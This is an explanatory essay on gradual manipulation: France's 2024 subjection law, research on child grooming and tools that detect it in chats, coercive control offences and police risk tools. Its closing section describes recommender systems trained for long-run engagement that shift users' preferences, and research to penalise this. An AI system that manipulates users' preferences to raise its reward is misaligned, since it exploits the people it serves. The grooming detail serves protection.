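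A single donation, even a ruinous one, can look like an act of faith, and the donor may defend it. Hundreds of similar donations after similar requests are much harder to explain that way. Looking at many cases together can therefore reveal a method that no single family could have proved, but only after the method has harmed many people.

The French Parliament's *LOI no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024) makes it a crime to place or keep a person in a state of psychological or physical subjection through "serious or repeated" pressure, or through techniques likely to impair their judgement. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if, for example, the victim is a minor, the offender leads a group devoted to such subjection, or the offence takes place online. Members of such a group who commit the offence as an organised gang face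 up to seven years and €1 million.

The word "or" matters for slow manipulation because it lets a court convict someone for many small acts of pressure, none of them serious alone. Laws on partner abuse have moved in a similar direction. Earlier French law covered people who exploited someone's subjection. The new French offence also covers those who bring it about and, unlike the fraud claim in *Molko*, doesn't require a lie.

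The law does require that the subjection seriously damage the victim's physical or mental health, or lead them to do or refrain from something with gravely harmful results for themselves. This requirement protects monasteries and demanding but harmless sects, and judges don't have to decide which changes of belief are legitimate. It also means that the offence is incomplete while the pressure is still building. A recruit on day 12 who is confused but healthy, with his savings intact, would probably not yet be a victim under this law.

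The same statute makes it a crime to use repeated pressure to persuade sick people to abandon medical treatment they clearly need. Defendants have a defence if the circumstances show that the patient made a free and informed decision, but not if the patient was in a state of subjection. Molko and Leal argued similarly that their decision to stay wasn't free, even though they knew the truth by then, because the Church had already impaired their judgement. French prosecutors will have to prove such impairment in each case, and the experts who disagreed about it in 1988 still disagree.

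## Grooming of children: warning signs that become clear only as a pattern

The court in *Molko* could start from a lie that recruiters told on the first day, but an adult who grooms a child for sexual abuse may at first do only what a good coach or uncle might also do, such as paying the child attention and helping busy parents. These acts count as grooming only because of their purpose. Other people can't see that purpose, so parents and teachers have to judge by the pattern.

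The abuser is usually someone the child knows. Elizabeth Jeglic, a psychologist at John Jay College, told the college's research magazine, IMPACT, that 7% of people who sexually abuse children are strangers to them and that 40% are other young people. Adults who groom a child often win over the parents and the school or club as well, which may make the people best placed to notice a problem less likely to suspect one.

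### How researchers built the Sexual Grooming Model

Researchers long disagreed about what grooming consists of. Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, collected 77 suspected grooming behaviours from 51 articles and books, then asked people who had published on the subject to rate how relevant each one was. Eighteen experts took part. The researchers kept the 42 behaviours that at least 14 of them considered relevant. At least 16 of the experts also endorsed each of the model's five stages:

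1. *Victim selection*: the adult picks out a child who seems vulnerable, for example because the child is lonely or poorly supervised.
2. *Access and isolation*: the adult finds ways to be with the child away from other people.
3. *Trust development*: the adult wins the confidence of the child and often of those responsible for the child.
4. *Desensitisation*: the adult gradually gets the child used to sexual topics and physical contact.
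5. *Maintenance after abuse*: the adult uses secrecy, affection, guilt or threats to keep the child from telling anyone.

An abuser may skip stages, combine them or return to an earlier one. A parent, for instance, already has access to the child. The model covers only grooming in person.

"Validation" here meant agreement among experts about behaviours taken from their own field's literature. The experts rejected 35 of the 77 behaviours, including babysitting and giving a child lifts home. But their agreement couldn't show whether the other 42 are more common in abusive relationships than in ordinary ones.

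### Which signs separate abuse from ordinary kindness

At first, researchers asked only survivors about the 42 behaviours. Winters and Jeglic (2021), in *The Sexual Grooming Scale–Victim Version*, turned the behaviours into a questionnaire and tested it on 115 adults who had survived abuse. A briefing from the Australian child-protection charity Bravehearts, *Understanding grooming* (2025), lists studies in which 97% to 100% of survivors reported at least one grooming behaviour. Those figures are less informative than they look because one of the 42 behaviours is being charming, nice or likeable.

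Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2023), in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, added the missing comparison by surveying 411 American adults who had survived childhood sexual abuse and 502 with no such history. Survivors described their abuser, while the others described a man they had spent a lot of time with as children. The researchers randomly assigned each person in the second group to choose a relative, a friend or acquaintance, or someone like a coach or teacher.

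| What the adult did | Survivors | People with no history of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Was charming, nice or likeable | 72% | 75% |
| Joined in childlike activities | 36% | 30% |
| Gave rewards or privileges | 24% | 19% |
| Was affectionate or loving | 55% | 39% |
| Did things alone with the child | 59% | 29% |
| Used inappropriate sexual language | 36% | 9% |
| Encouraged secrets | 32% | 3% |
| Separated the child from friends and family | 29% | 2% |
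| Touched the child in a way that seemed accidental | 38% | 3% |

The last four behaviours distinguish the groups sharply, while the first three barely do. Survivors reported an average of 14 of the 42 behaviours, and the others reported an average of seven. Harmless men therefore typically show several "grooming behaviours", and a parent who treated each one as a warning would suspect nearly everybody.

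Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 100 men who spend a lot of time with a child is abusing or grooming that child. Learning that a man does things alone with the child raises the chance to about two in 100, because survivors reported this twice as often. Learning that he is separating the child from friends and family raises it to about one in eight. That isn't proof, but it is ample reason to step in. (Jeglic and colleagues describe separation as 20 times more likely in cases of abuse, but 20 is a ratio of odds. The percentages differ by a factor of 14.)

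The same act can mean different things depending on who does it. Among people with no history of abuse, 36% of those describing a relative said he had given them rewards or privileges, compared with 6% of those describing a coach, teacher or religious leader. Such treats are therefore more unusual from a coach than from a relative. Sexual talk and sexual touching, however, were warning signs in every kind of relationship.

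Men who worked or volunteered with young people were more common in the group without abuse, at 42% compared with 9%. The researchers had told a third of that group to describe a coach, teacher or similar figure, so the gap doesn't show whether youth workers are safer than other men.

The researchers also worded the question differently for each group, asking survivors what their abuser might have done to gain their trust and asking the others, more neutrally, how the man had developed trust. Because survivors knew how the relationship had ended, they may have reinterpreted real or apparent kindness. This is less of a problem for blunt behaviours, such as telling a child to keep a secret. But secrecy belongs to the last stage of the model, so an adult who asks for it may already have abused the child.

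Only 35% of survivors said the abuser had persuaded them that his behaviour was acceptable. In many cases, grooming may not change the child's preferences, because the abuser needs only privacy and the child's silence. Watching what the adult does would therefore be more useful than watching for a change in the child's values, which would probably miss many of those cases.

### Signs that look obvious afterwards

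When a case becomes public, people ask how everyone around the child could have missed it. Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, gave 526 students a story about John, a teacher who coaches a boys' baseball team. One version included common grooming behaviours, and another left them out. A third repeated the first and added that a court had convicted John of molesting 20 children. Readers of that version had to ignore the ending and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would have thought it that he was a child molester.

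Grooming warning signs raised the average suspicion rating from 17 to 31, and revealing the outcome raised it to 61. The second increase is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how well one would have predicted something after learning that it happened. Readers found physical contact and time alone with children inappropriate more often than they did charm or volunteering.

In *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, Winters and Jeglic (2016) then tested whether some stages are easier to spot than others. They gave 393 students one of six versions of a revised story, in which John showed the behaviours of one stage, of all four stages that precede abuse, or of none. This time the ratings did not differ significantly between versions. They averaged 17 when John showed all four stages and 13 when he showed none.

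The revised story left out the physical contact that readers of the first story had most often called inappropriate, which may explain the different result. It may also be too strong to conclude that students recognised nothing. Their average ratings of how likely John was to abuse the boy in the future were 18 and 8. With about 60 to 70 students per version, a test across all six versions could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the whole pattern of milder signs made the students slightly suspicious at most.

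Training doesn't remove hindsight bias. Scurich, Güney and Dietz (2022), in *Hindsight bias in assessing child sexual abuse*, asked 371 jury-eligible adults to rate interactions between an adult and children. Their ratings doubled in hindsight, even among people trained to identify possible abuse. This matters when a jury decides whether a school or club should have known. A witness who now says "I always had a feeling about him" may be sincere but wrong, so here too investigators should look for records from the time.

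Parents and teachers probably won't find the signs obvious while there is still time to act. Children often don't tell anyone either; Jeglic told IMPACT that only about one in five does so within a month. One solution is to set rules that don't require anyone to judge a colleague's motives. National Children's Alliance's *The Real Red Flags of Grooming* recommends policies such as no unsupervised one-to-one time and keeping other adults in sight. If a coach then takes a child off alone, a colleague can point out the broken rule without accusing him of grooming.

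Such rules place little burden on innocent adults and still allow close relationships that benefit children. Jeglic and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 mentoring programmes in which young people with a mentor did better at school and had fewer behavioural problems. Jeglic and colleagues also suggest matching the response to the behaviour, from closer monitoring or written feedback to stopping contact and calling the authorities. Sexual touching, sexual talk or exposing a child to sexual material calls for an immediate investigation.

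### Why software has to follow the whole conversation

An online platform may have a record of every message, while no parent or teacher has such a record of an adult's behaviour in person. But a friendly question from an adult who is grooming a child can be word for word the same as one from another child. A filter that checks each message separately will miss such questions or block a lot of ordinary chat.

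Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, studied how to detect grooming while a conversation is still going on. Their system classifies overlapping stretches of 50 messages and raises an alarm when enough recent stretches look suspicious, so it relies on accumulated evidence, as a cumulative detector does. But every stretch of a grooming chat was labelled as grooming in the training data, including harmless small talk, so the system learned to treat some small talk as dangerous.

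An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, used labels for individual messages instead. Their model decides after every message whether to raise an alarm. Training gave larger rewards for earlier correct alarms and larger penalties for hasty alarms on harmless messages. They tested the model on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall figures.

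| System | Grooming chats flagged (of 69) | Alarms raised at a risky message | Ordinary chats flagged (of 11,733) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and colleagues' method | 69 | 15 | about 252 |
| Message labels only | 69 | 22 | about 40 |
| Message labels and speed reward | 68 | 59 | about 56 |

The older method caught every grooming chat, but usually because it had reacted to something harmless. The new one missed a single chat and usually raised the alarm for a good reason. When the researchers rewarded all correct alarms equally, whatever their timing, the model raised alarms sooner, but the share that were correct fell from 47.5% to 15.8%. (They counted an alarm at a harmless message as wrong, even in a grooming chat.)

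Even an early alarm may come after hundreds of messages. On average the alarm came within the first fifth of the conversation, but the grooming chats averaged about 2,050 messages. The labels also count trust-building as harmless, because ordinary chats contain the same kind of talk, so an alarm is correct only once the adult has moved on to something worse. It may come in time to prevent a meeting, but not to prevent all harm.

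False alarms would be a bigger problem in real use. In the test, about one chat in 170 was grooming. If the rate on a real platform were one in 10,000, the new system would flag about 4,800 innocent chats for every 99 grooming chats it caught, so about one alarm in 50 would be correct.

Even that may be optimistic, because the ordinary chats in the test were fragments averaging only 36 messages, and a longer chat gives a system more chances to raise a false alarm. If false alarms came at the same rate per message, a friendship of 2,050 messages would have about a one in four chance of setting one off.

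Much of the research also relies on conversations with no child in them. Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming*, note that the two most widely used datasets draw on chats in which adult decoys posed as minors. A decoy trying to expose an offender may not write as a frightened or flattered child would. Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues pooled many studies and found that the most accurate type of system was right 92% of the time. But accuracy means little when grooming is rare. In An and colleagues' test, a system that never raised an alarm would have been right 99.4% of the time.

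### Roblox's Sentinel

The gaming platform Roblox has run a detector called Sentinel on its live chat since late 2024, and it released the code in August 2025. According to Roblox (2025), Sentinel converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with two collections. One comes from users with a long record of good behaviour, and the other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators had removed for endangering children. A message gets a higher risk score if it is closer to the second collection.

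Sentinel measures the *skewness* of a user's scores over time, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. One high score isn't enough for a flag. In an invented example, one user sends 190 messages that score 0 and ten that score 1, while another sends 200 that all score close to 0.05. Both average about 0.05, but only the first user's scores are highly skewed. Using skewness instead of a total also avoids penalising people for chatting a lot.

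Trained analysts, many of them former FBI or CIA agents, review the flagged cases, and their decisions supply new examples for the system. Roblox's *Sentinel*, the guide published with the code, says the system prioritizes catching cases over avoiding false alarms, and that its flags are candidates for fuller investigation. That seems like the right choice as long as the analysts can keep up and nobody treats a flag as a finding of guilt.

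In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Roblox users sent about 6.1 billion messages a day, so there was roughly one report for every 900 million messages. Roblox credits Sentinel's proactive approach with 35% of the cases it detected in that period. By April 2026, according to S&P Global, Roblox said its algorithms had flagged 75% of what it reported to the centre before any user complained. This second figure covers all of the company's algorithms, so the two figures don't show that Sentinel improved.

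Roblox did not say how many innocent users Sentinel flagged, how many groomers it missed or how many of the 1,200 reports led to an arrest. It also had an interest in making the system look good. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) notes that a lawsuit in Iowa accused the company of designing its platform in ways that exposed children to abusers. The reports are good evidence that Sentinel finds cases worth investigating, but they can't show what share of grooming it catches.

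### Laws that apply before any physical offence

Some laws let police act before an adult has touched or even met a child. Winters and colleagues report that by 2017, grooming laws in 63 countries dealt only with soliciting minors online. In the United States, it is a federal crime to persuade, entice or coerce someone to travel across state lines for unlawful sexual activity, or to attempt to do so. Several states have similar laws that don't require travel between states.

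Many laws against online grooming don't cover grooming in person. Even the broader ones usually apply only once the adult tries to persuade the child to do something. Befriending a child and giving them presents remain legal, because a ban would also stop ordinary adults from doing both.

Jeglic and colleagues suggest that documented warning signs could help prosecutors support a child's account, although the signs cannot prove that abuse took place.

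## Coercive control: how the law moved from single incidents to a course of conduct

A law against grooming can be written to apply only once an adult tries to persuade a child to do something, but abuse between partners may never include a step that distinct. Asking to see a girlfriend's messages, sulking when she visits her sister and wanting receipts for the shopping are all legal, and people in ordinary relationships sometimes do one of them. *Coercive control* is the use of many such acts, often alongside threats or violence, to take over another person's daily life. Criminal courts had no good way to deal with it while they looked at one act at a time. In 2015 England and Wales began to judge the acts together as a *course of conduct*, the legal term for a series of acts that form a pattern.

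### Stark's case against policing by incident

Evan Stark, an American sociologist who helped found one of the first US shelters for battered women, set out the argument behind this change in *Coercive Control* (2007). Police called to a house usually ask what happened that night and judge its seriousness by the injuries. Stark argued that this fails in most abusive relationships, where assaults are frequent but cause little injury. An officer sees the result of a shove or a slap, treats it as minor and leaves, and the next officer doesn't take it into account. The police judge each incident alone, as the inspector with Shewhart's control chart judges each reading, so they could attend fifty incidents in one household without finding a serious one.

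Stark also thought that a controlled woman loses her liberty and independence more than her physical safety, so even a perfect count of the assaults would miss the main harm. Her partner decides whom she sees, what she spends, what she wears and when she may go out. Stark compared this to kidnapping, which is a serious crime even if the captive is unhurt. The comparison also helps explain why victims stay, which puzzles people who picture the abuse as separate assaults between which the victim is free to leave.

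Australian police records give him some support. The *Coercive control monitoring report* (2026) from BOCSAR, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, covers the 473 cases police recorded in the first 18 months after the state made coercive control a crime. Each case is a course of conduct, and the average case included four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Harassment, monitoring or tracking | 56% |
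| Threats or intimidation | 53% |
| Financial abuse | 52% |
| Shaming, degrading or humiliating | 46% |
| Social isolation or cultural abuse | 44% |
| Physical violence | 30% |
| Depriving the victim of liberty, or other control | 24% |

Police probably file some violent cases as assault instead, so the 30% may understate how often violence and control go together.

Coercive control can be dangerous even without physical violence. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, Mark Speakman, then attorney general of New South Wales, said it typically precedes killings by partners in the state, often with no recorded physical violence. Most victims are not killed, however. Police in England and Wales record about 56,000 coercive control offences a year, compared with about 113 domestic homicides.

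### What friends, doctors and police can see

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress* describes two women in England and Wales, whom it calls Sophia and Maggie, who had relationships with the same man. He sent Sophia supportive messages every day while she was going through a difficult time. Later he objected to male friends she had known for years, dictated how she looked and turned up wherever she went. Because he had been so kind, she felt guilty when he complained. With Maggie, he was checking her phone, blocking her friends and choosing her clothes within months, and at first she took this for concern. He eventually sexually abused both women. He went to prison for controlling or coercive behaviour, rape and other offences.

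The early steps were small, but both women ended up far from where they started. Sophia says she was strong and independent before she met him and "completely drained" by the end. Neither woman's account suggests that she came to want the life he imposed. Their sense of what was normal seems to have changed more than their values did. For a long time Sophia thought she was being overly dramatic. She understood how serious it was only when she saw the list of charges, which brought together things that had happened to her one at a time.

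Maggie's partner was charming in public and made his remarks to her out of earshot, so other people rarely heard them, but they did notice that she had become shy and went out less. A friend may learn more by comparing a woman with how she was before the relationship than by watching her partner. Other signs are friendships that end without a quarrel, plans she cancels at short notice, and having to ask for money she has earned. A doctor may notice a partner who comes to every appointment and answers for the patient. None of these signs is proof, since depression or a new baby can also keep someone at home. It is safer to ask her about them when her partner is not there.

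Police have their own records, but these often contain no earlier report. In New South Wales, police already had a record of domestic violence by the same person against 31% of the victims, so an officer could have linked the new report to an old one. For 53%, police had no earlier record of domestic violence by anyone, so they had to identify the whole pattern from the first report.

### Section 76, element by element

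English law already judged some acts together under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which made it a crime to harass someone through a course of conduct. The Act helped people stalked by strangers or former partners, but it worked badly for couples who were still together. In 2010 the Court of Appeal quashed the harassment conviction of a man who had repeatedly been violent to his girlfriend, because it did not regard outbursts in a volatile relationship as a course of harassment. The government widened its definition of domestic violence in 2013 to include patterns of incidents, and SMB's *Controlling Coercive Behaviour* (2021), a legal briefing, describes the new coercive control offence as a direct response to that change.

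Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, prosecutors must first prove that the accused "repeatedly or continuously" behaved in a controlling or coercive way. The section doesn't define "controlling" or "coercive" or set a minimum number of acts, and no single act has to be a crime. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, describes controlling behaviour as acts that make a person subordinate or dependent, for example by isolating them, exploiting their resources or regulating their everyday life. It describes coercive behaviour as a continuing act or pattern of abuse, such as threats or humiliation, used to harm, punish or frighten.

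The two people must also be "personally connected". The *Serious Crime Act 2015* at first covered former partners only if they still lived together, so a man could not be convicted of this offence for anything he did after moving out. According to *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* (Odysseos, 2023), that restriction ended on 5 April 2023. The offence now covers former partners, relatives and people who share a child, wherever they live.

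Under section 76, prosecutors must prove that the behaviour had a "serious effect" on the victim. They can show either that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or that the behaviour caused serious alarm or distress with a substantial adverse effect on the victim's usual day-to-day activities. The second route allows a conviction even if the defendant never threatened violence. But it requires alarm or distress, so section 76 is hardest to use when the manipulation has worked so well that the victim no longer objects. For example, a woman who has come to believe that her partner is right to choose her friends may have lost most of them without feeling alarmed.

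Finally, the accused must have known, or ought to have known, that the behaviour would have a serious effect. He ought to have known if a reasonable person with the same information would have, so a man who sincerely believes his rules are loving can still be guilty.

An accused person has a defence if he believed he was acting in the other person's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. Someone who takes charge of the bank cards of a spouse with dementia might rely on it. Once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, prosecutors have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence is not available for behaviour that made the victim fear violence. The maximum sentence for the offence is five years.

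### Scotland and Australia

The Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 and the newer Australian offences also punish a course of conduct, but they differ over what the accused must have intended and whether the victim must have suffered.

| | England and Wales | Scotland | New South Wales | Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Victims covered | Partners, former partners, relatives, people who share a child | Partners and former partners | Partners and former partners | Partners, former partners, relatives and some people in informal care |
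| State of mind | Knew, or ought to have known, of the serious effect | Intended harm or was reckless about it | Intended to coerce or control | Intended to coerce or control |
| Must the victim have suffered the effect? | Yes | No, if a reasonable person would think harm likely | No, if a reasonable person would think fear or serious disruption of daily life likely | No, if harm was reasonably likely |
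| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 14 years | 7 years | 14 years |

Scottish law deals better with a victim who has adapted to the abuse. A court there can convict because a reasonable person would expect the behaviour to cause physical or psychological harm, even if the victim says she is content. It therefore matters less that small steps may have changed her idea of what is acceptable. A court may also treat a relationship as abusive when neither partner sees it that way, which is harder under English law.

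Among other Australian states, Tasmania has had separate offences of economic and emotional abuse since its Family Violence Act 2004, and Western Australia has promised a coercive control law for 2027, according to OUTinPerth's *Coercive control legislation promised in 2027* (2026).

A new offence doesn't quickly change what police record. Caithness Business' *Domestic abuse recorded by the police in Scotland, 2024-25* (2026) gives official figures for 39,711 domestic abuse crimes. Common assault made up 37% of them, threatening and abusive behaviour 14%, and crimes against public justice another 14%. The course-of-conduct offence was not among these three, so it could have made up at most about one crime in seven.

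### From a police record to a conviction

Police in England and Wales recorded 56,123 coercive control offences in the year to March 2026, up from 9,053 in the year to March 2018 (Jacques, 2019, *Coercive control offences have almost doubled in the past year*). The Office for National Statistics thinks the rise may reflect police getting better at recognising the offence. It cannot say how common coercive control is, because the questions in its crime survey don't match the legal definition.

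Charges have risen too. The CPS counted 198 in 2016, 798 in 2017, 4,955 in 2024 and 3,149 in the first half of 2025. At the 2025 pace, prosecutors would bring about 11 charges for every 100 offences that police now record, compared with about nine when the offence was new. These ratios are rough because the charges in a given period don't all come from the offences recorded in it.

Individual police forces track the outcomes of their cases, and some have much lower charge rates. West Midlands Police recorded 4,316 offences in 2025, of which 191 (4.4%) had led to a charge or summons. Devon and Cornwall Police (2026) list 29 charges or summonses for 2023, equal to about 4% of the 667 offences the force recorded that year, according to Dawlish Today's *Number of offences involving coercive behaviour revealed*. Swansea Bay News' *Local forces top the table* gives a rate of 11.16% for South Wales.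 The CPS total may look better partly because it includes charges that prosecutors added to cases police had recorded as other offences.

For comparison, 7.3% of all crimes with a victim led to a charge in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). Police never identified a suspect in 40.9% of those crimes, and excluding them raises the charge rate to about 12%. Victims of coercive control can nearly always name the suspect, so 12% is a fairer comparison for the 4% rate than 7.3% is.

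The ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) gives the latest conviction figures, but only for domestic abuse as a whole. Of 61,104 prosecutions that finished in the year to March 2026, 44,688 (73%) ended in a conviction. Of the 16,416 that failed, 7,599 did so for reasons connected with the victim, such as withdrawing a statement or not coming to court, and only 2,490 were acquittals. If coercive control cases follow the same pattern, most of those that fail do so before they reach a courtroom, and a defendant who gets there is more likely than not to be convicted.

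The offence itself is part of the explanation. A victim who depends on the accused for money or housing has strong reasons to withdraw, and the abuser has often spent years creating that dependence. Investigators must also reconstruct months or years of behaviour, when they could charge the accused with a recent assault instead. In New South Wales, 39% of coercive control cases led only to other charges, mostly for intimidation, stalking or assault, and 56% led to no charge. An assault charge can protect the victim sooner, but it takes the case back to a single incident, and the sentence may reflect only that incident.

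New South Wales laid 22 coercive control charges in those 18 months. By the end of 2025, a court had found one proven, prosecutors had withdrawn four and 17 were still pending. SBS's *Why landmark coercive control laws have only led to a handful* reports that advocates blame an "incredibly high" legal threshold for the low number. They may be right that intent is hard to prove, but new offences usually start slowly. England and Wales, with about seven times as many people, had 198 charges in the first full year. Adjusted for population, that is about 28 charges a year, compared with about 15 in New South Wales.

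### Evidence that proves a pattern

The best evidence is dated and comes from more than one source. Phone records can show forty calls during a single shift. Bank statements may show that a woman's wages went into an account she couldn't use, and location data may show that someone was following her. Friends, colleagues and doctors can say when she stopped coming to things or began asking permission. Each item may have an innocent explanation, so investigators usually put them in a timeline, which makes it harder to explain them all separately.

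This kind of evidence also reduces the burden on the victim. The CPS says it now encourages prosecutions that don't rely solely on her testimony, and the ONS notes that a trial can go ahead even if she doesn't appear as a witness. A former partner's account can also help. Sophia and Maggie described the same progression from intense affection to rules about friends and appearance, and a jury would find it hard to explain that as one unhappy relationship.

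### Risk tools that ask about the pattern

An officer at the door has to recognise that there may be a pattern before anybody builds a timeline. Many British forces use a checklist of 27 mostly yes-or-no questions called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-Based Violence). *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse* (Myhill, 2023) found that the answers depended on which officer filled in the form, most strongly for the questions about control and least for those about physical injuries. An officer can see a bruise, but may learn about control only by asking the right follow-up question.

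The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, designed the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA) to fix this. Its open questions let the victim describe daily life. In 2017 officers tried an early version in parts of Sussex, the West Midlands and Humberside while other areas kept their existing form. The College's *New tool to help keep domestic abuse victims safe being tested* reports that risk assessments became more accurate and that victims disclosed more controlling behaviour. When the College launched DARA in 2022, it reported a 38% increase in the proportion of officers whose risk decision matched an expert's. This is a relative increase, so if half the officers had matched the expert before, 69% would do so now.

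These results are encouraging, but the College was evaluating its own tool. Wire's *Domestic abuse risk assessment* also explains that the pilot used a "non-equivalent group design", meaning that officers were not randomly assigned to the two forms, so some of the improvement may have come from differences between the areas. The charity SafeLives concluded from the evaluation that any tool needs intensive training alongside it.

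In 2025 Jess Phillips, the minister responsible for tackling violence against women, told the BBC that DASH doesn't work. Swansea University (2025) replied with a study of 1,000 cases from Dyfed-Powys Police and called DASH an effective predictor of deadly abuse. Officers had graded cases as high risk about five times as often when deadly violence followed as when there was no further incident. Given one case of each kind, DASH would rank the one followed by deadly violence higher 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For persistent abuse, which is closer to coercive control, the figure was 62%. Both figures are modest, and they don't show whether DASH is better than DARA, because the DARA pilot tested whether officers recognised abuse, not whether they could predict it.

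The NPCC's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), a statement from Britain's police chiefs, recommends DARA for the first officers to arrive but describes both tools as snapshots. DARA captures more of the history because officers ask the victim about it, so the result depends on how well she remembers a gradual change. Comparing her answers with those from earlier visits would make DARA more like a cumulative detector.

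### Objections to the offence

People ought to be able to tell in advance whether their conduct is criminal. Section 76 makes that difficult, because each act may be legal and nobody can say which one completes the offence. Its supporters can reply that harassment law has worked this way since 1997, and that prosecutors must also prove a serious effect which the accused should have foreseen. This answers the worry that a man could be convicted for occasionally sulking or fussing over money. It is less convincing for borderline relationships, where two juries could reasonably disagree about the same facts.

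Critics also fear that the law will reach too far into private life, where many couples agree that one of them will manage the money and some religious households follow strict rules about dress. New South Wales guards against this by requiring an intention to coerce or control, while England relies on the effect on the victim and the best-interests defence. The English version seems better suited to slow manipulation, because someone can take over a partner's life through jealousy or anxiety without planning to. But it is also more likely to punish someone who was merely oblivious.

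A more practical danger is that police will mistake the victim for the abuser. An officer may meet a calm, charming man and a woman who is shouting, and the man may have saved every angry message she sent. A law that depends on records can favour the partner who controls them. None of the 22 people charged in New South Wales was a woman, but this is only mildly reassuring, because women were the alleged offenders in about 5% of recorded cases, and at that rate one would expect only about one woman among 22 people.

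Victims can also end up in court for crimes their abusers pressured them to commit. Norris (2026) reports in *They were victims of domestic abuse. They ended up under arrest* that police arrested hundreds of people in this position. CWJ (2025), a legal charity for women, notes that nearly 70% of women in prison or under probation supervision in England and Wales are known to have suffered domestic abuse, though that figure doesn't show how many offended because of the abuse. The charity wants an effective legal defence for people whose abusers coerced them into crime, and closer work between police and specialist women's services. Such a defence would apply the reasoning behind section 76 to the victim's own acts, since the court would judge a theft or a false statement together with the months of pressure before it.

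*The criminalisation of coercive control* (2025), an Australian study based on interviews with 130 victims, found widespread support among them for a specific offence, along with caution about the risks.

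## AI systems rewarded for what users come to want: a simulated recommender and a chatbot trained on approval

Software can gradually change what someone wants without anyone planning it. The clearest case is a *recommender system*, which picks the videos, posts or products each user sees. A recommender trained to keep people engaged can score higher by changing what they find engaging.

### How training can favour changing the user

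Older recommenders are mostly *myopic*, meaning they pick whatever the user is most likely to click on next. YouTube, Meta and others have since worked on recommenders designed to maximize engagement over many visits. They usually train these by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high total reward.

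Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app shows a woman ten videos a day and she watches five. If she cared more about celebrity quarrels, she would watch seven, because the app never runs out of videos about them. Getting her interested takes ten days, during which she watches only four a day. A myopic recommender would avoid those ten days because they reduce immediate views. A recommender that maximizes total views would accept them. It would be ten views behind after day 10, catch up on day 15, and have 670 views instead of 500 after 100 days.

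During training, the software tries many sequences of videos on many people. Sequences that happen to draw people towards quarrels earn more reward in total, so training makes them more common. Nobody has to program the software to change people, and it needs no concept of a preference. It can still meet the definition of manipulation if the sequences work by exploiting a weakness in people's judgement.

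The company's usual figures would not reveal the change, because they count clicks, and people click on what they have come to want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still seem to perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged. They call the changes a recommender causes *induced preference shifts* and propose a way to predict them before the system's release.

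### Testing a recommender on simulated users

The researchers could not directly observe real people's preferences to check predictions, so they simulated users whose preferences they knew. They represented each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle. The closer the two directions were, the more engaging the user found the item. Users chose from the items the recommender showed them, partly at random but with a bias towards engaging ones. After each choice, they adjusted their tastes slightly towards what they expected to see in future.

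The simulated users all started with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers designed them to choose more consistently when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there. The recommender trained for long-run engagement moved users' tastes far from where they began and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less.

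To predict such shifts, the researchers collected 10,000 records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had picked, each covering ten choices. They used most of these to train a neural network to estimate what a user would want next. The records didn't include preferences, so they trained the network to predict the user's next pick by combining its estimate with an assumed rule for how people choose. To test a new recommender, they had it choose items for a simulated person, used the network to simulate the pick, added the items and the pick to the person's history, and repeated the process. The network's estimates were almost as good as an exact calculation using the rules behind the users' behaviour.

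Carroll and his co-authors avoided defining which predicted shifts were bad by listing some changes they trusted, called *safe shifts*, and flagging anything far from them. One safe shift was no change (a fixed baseline). The other was the change that would happen if the recommender showed items at random (a counterfactual baseline). Ideally, they would have used what people would come to want if they could see all available content and fully control how their tastes developed, but random recommendations were the nearest thing they could simulate.

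They measured the distance by scoring the items a user picked against both her preferences at the time and the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. The distance is large if she enjoys what she is watching but would have hated it without the recommender. To keep it small, they trained some recommenders on an equally weighted sum of three scores: engagement by her current preferences, by her initial preferences and by the preferences she would have had under random recommendations.

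| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

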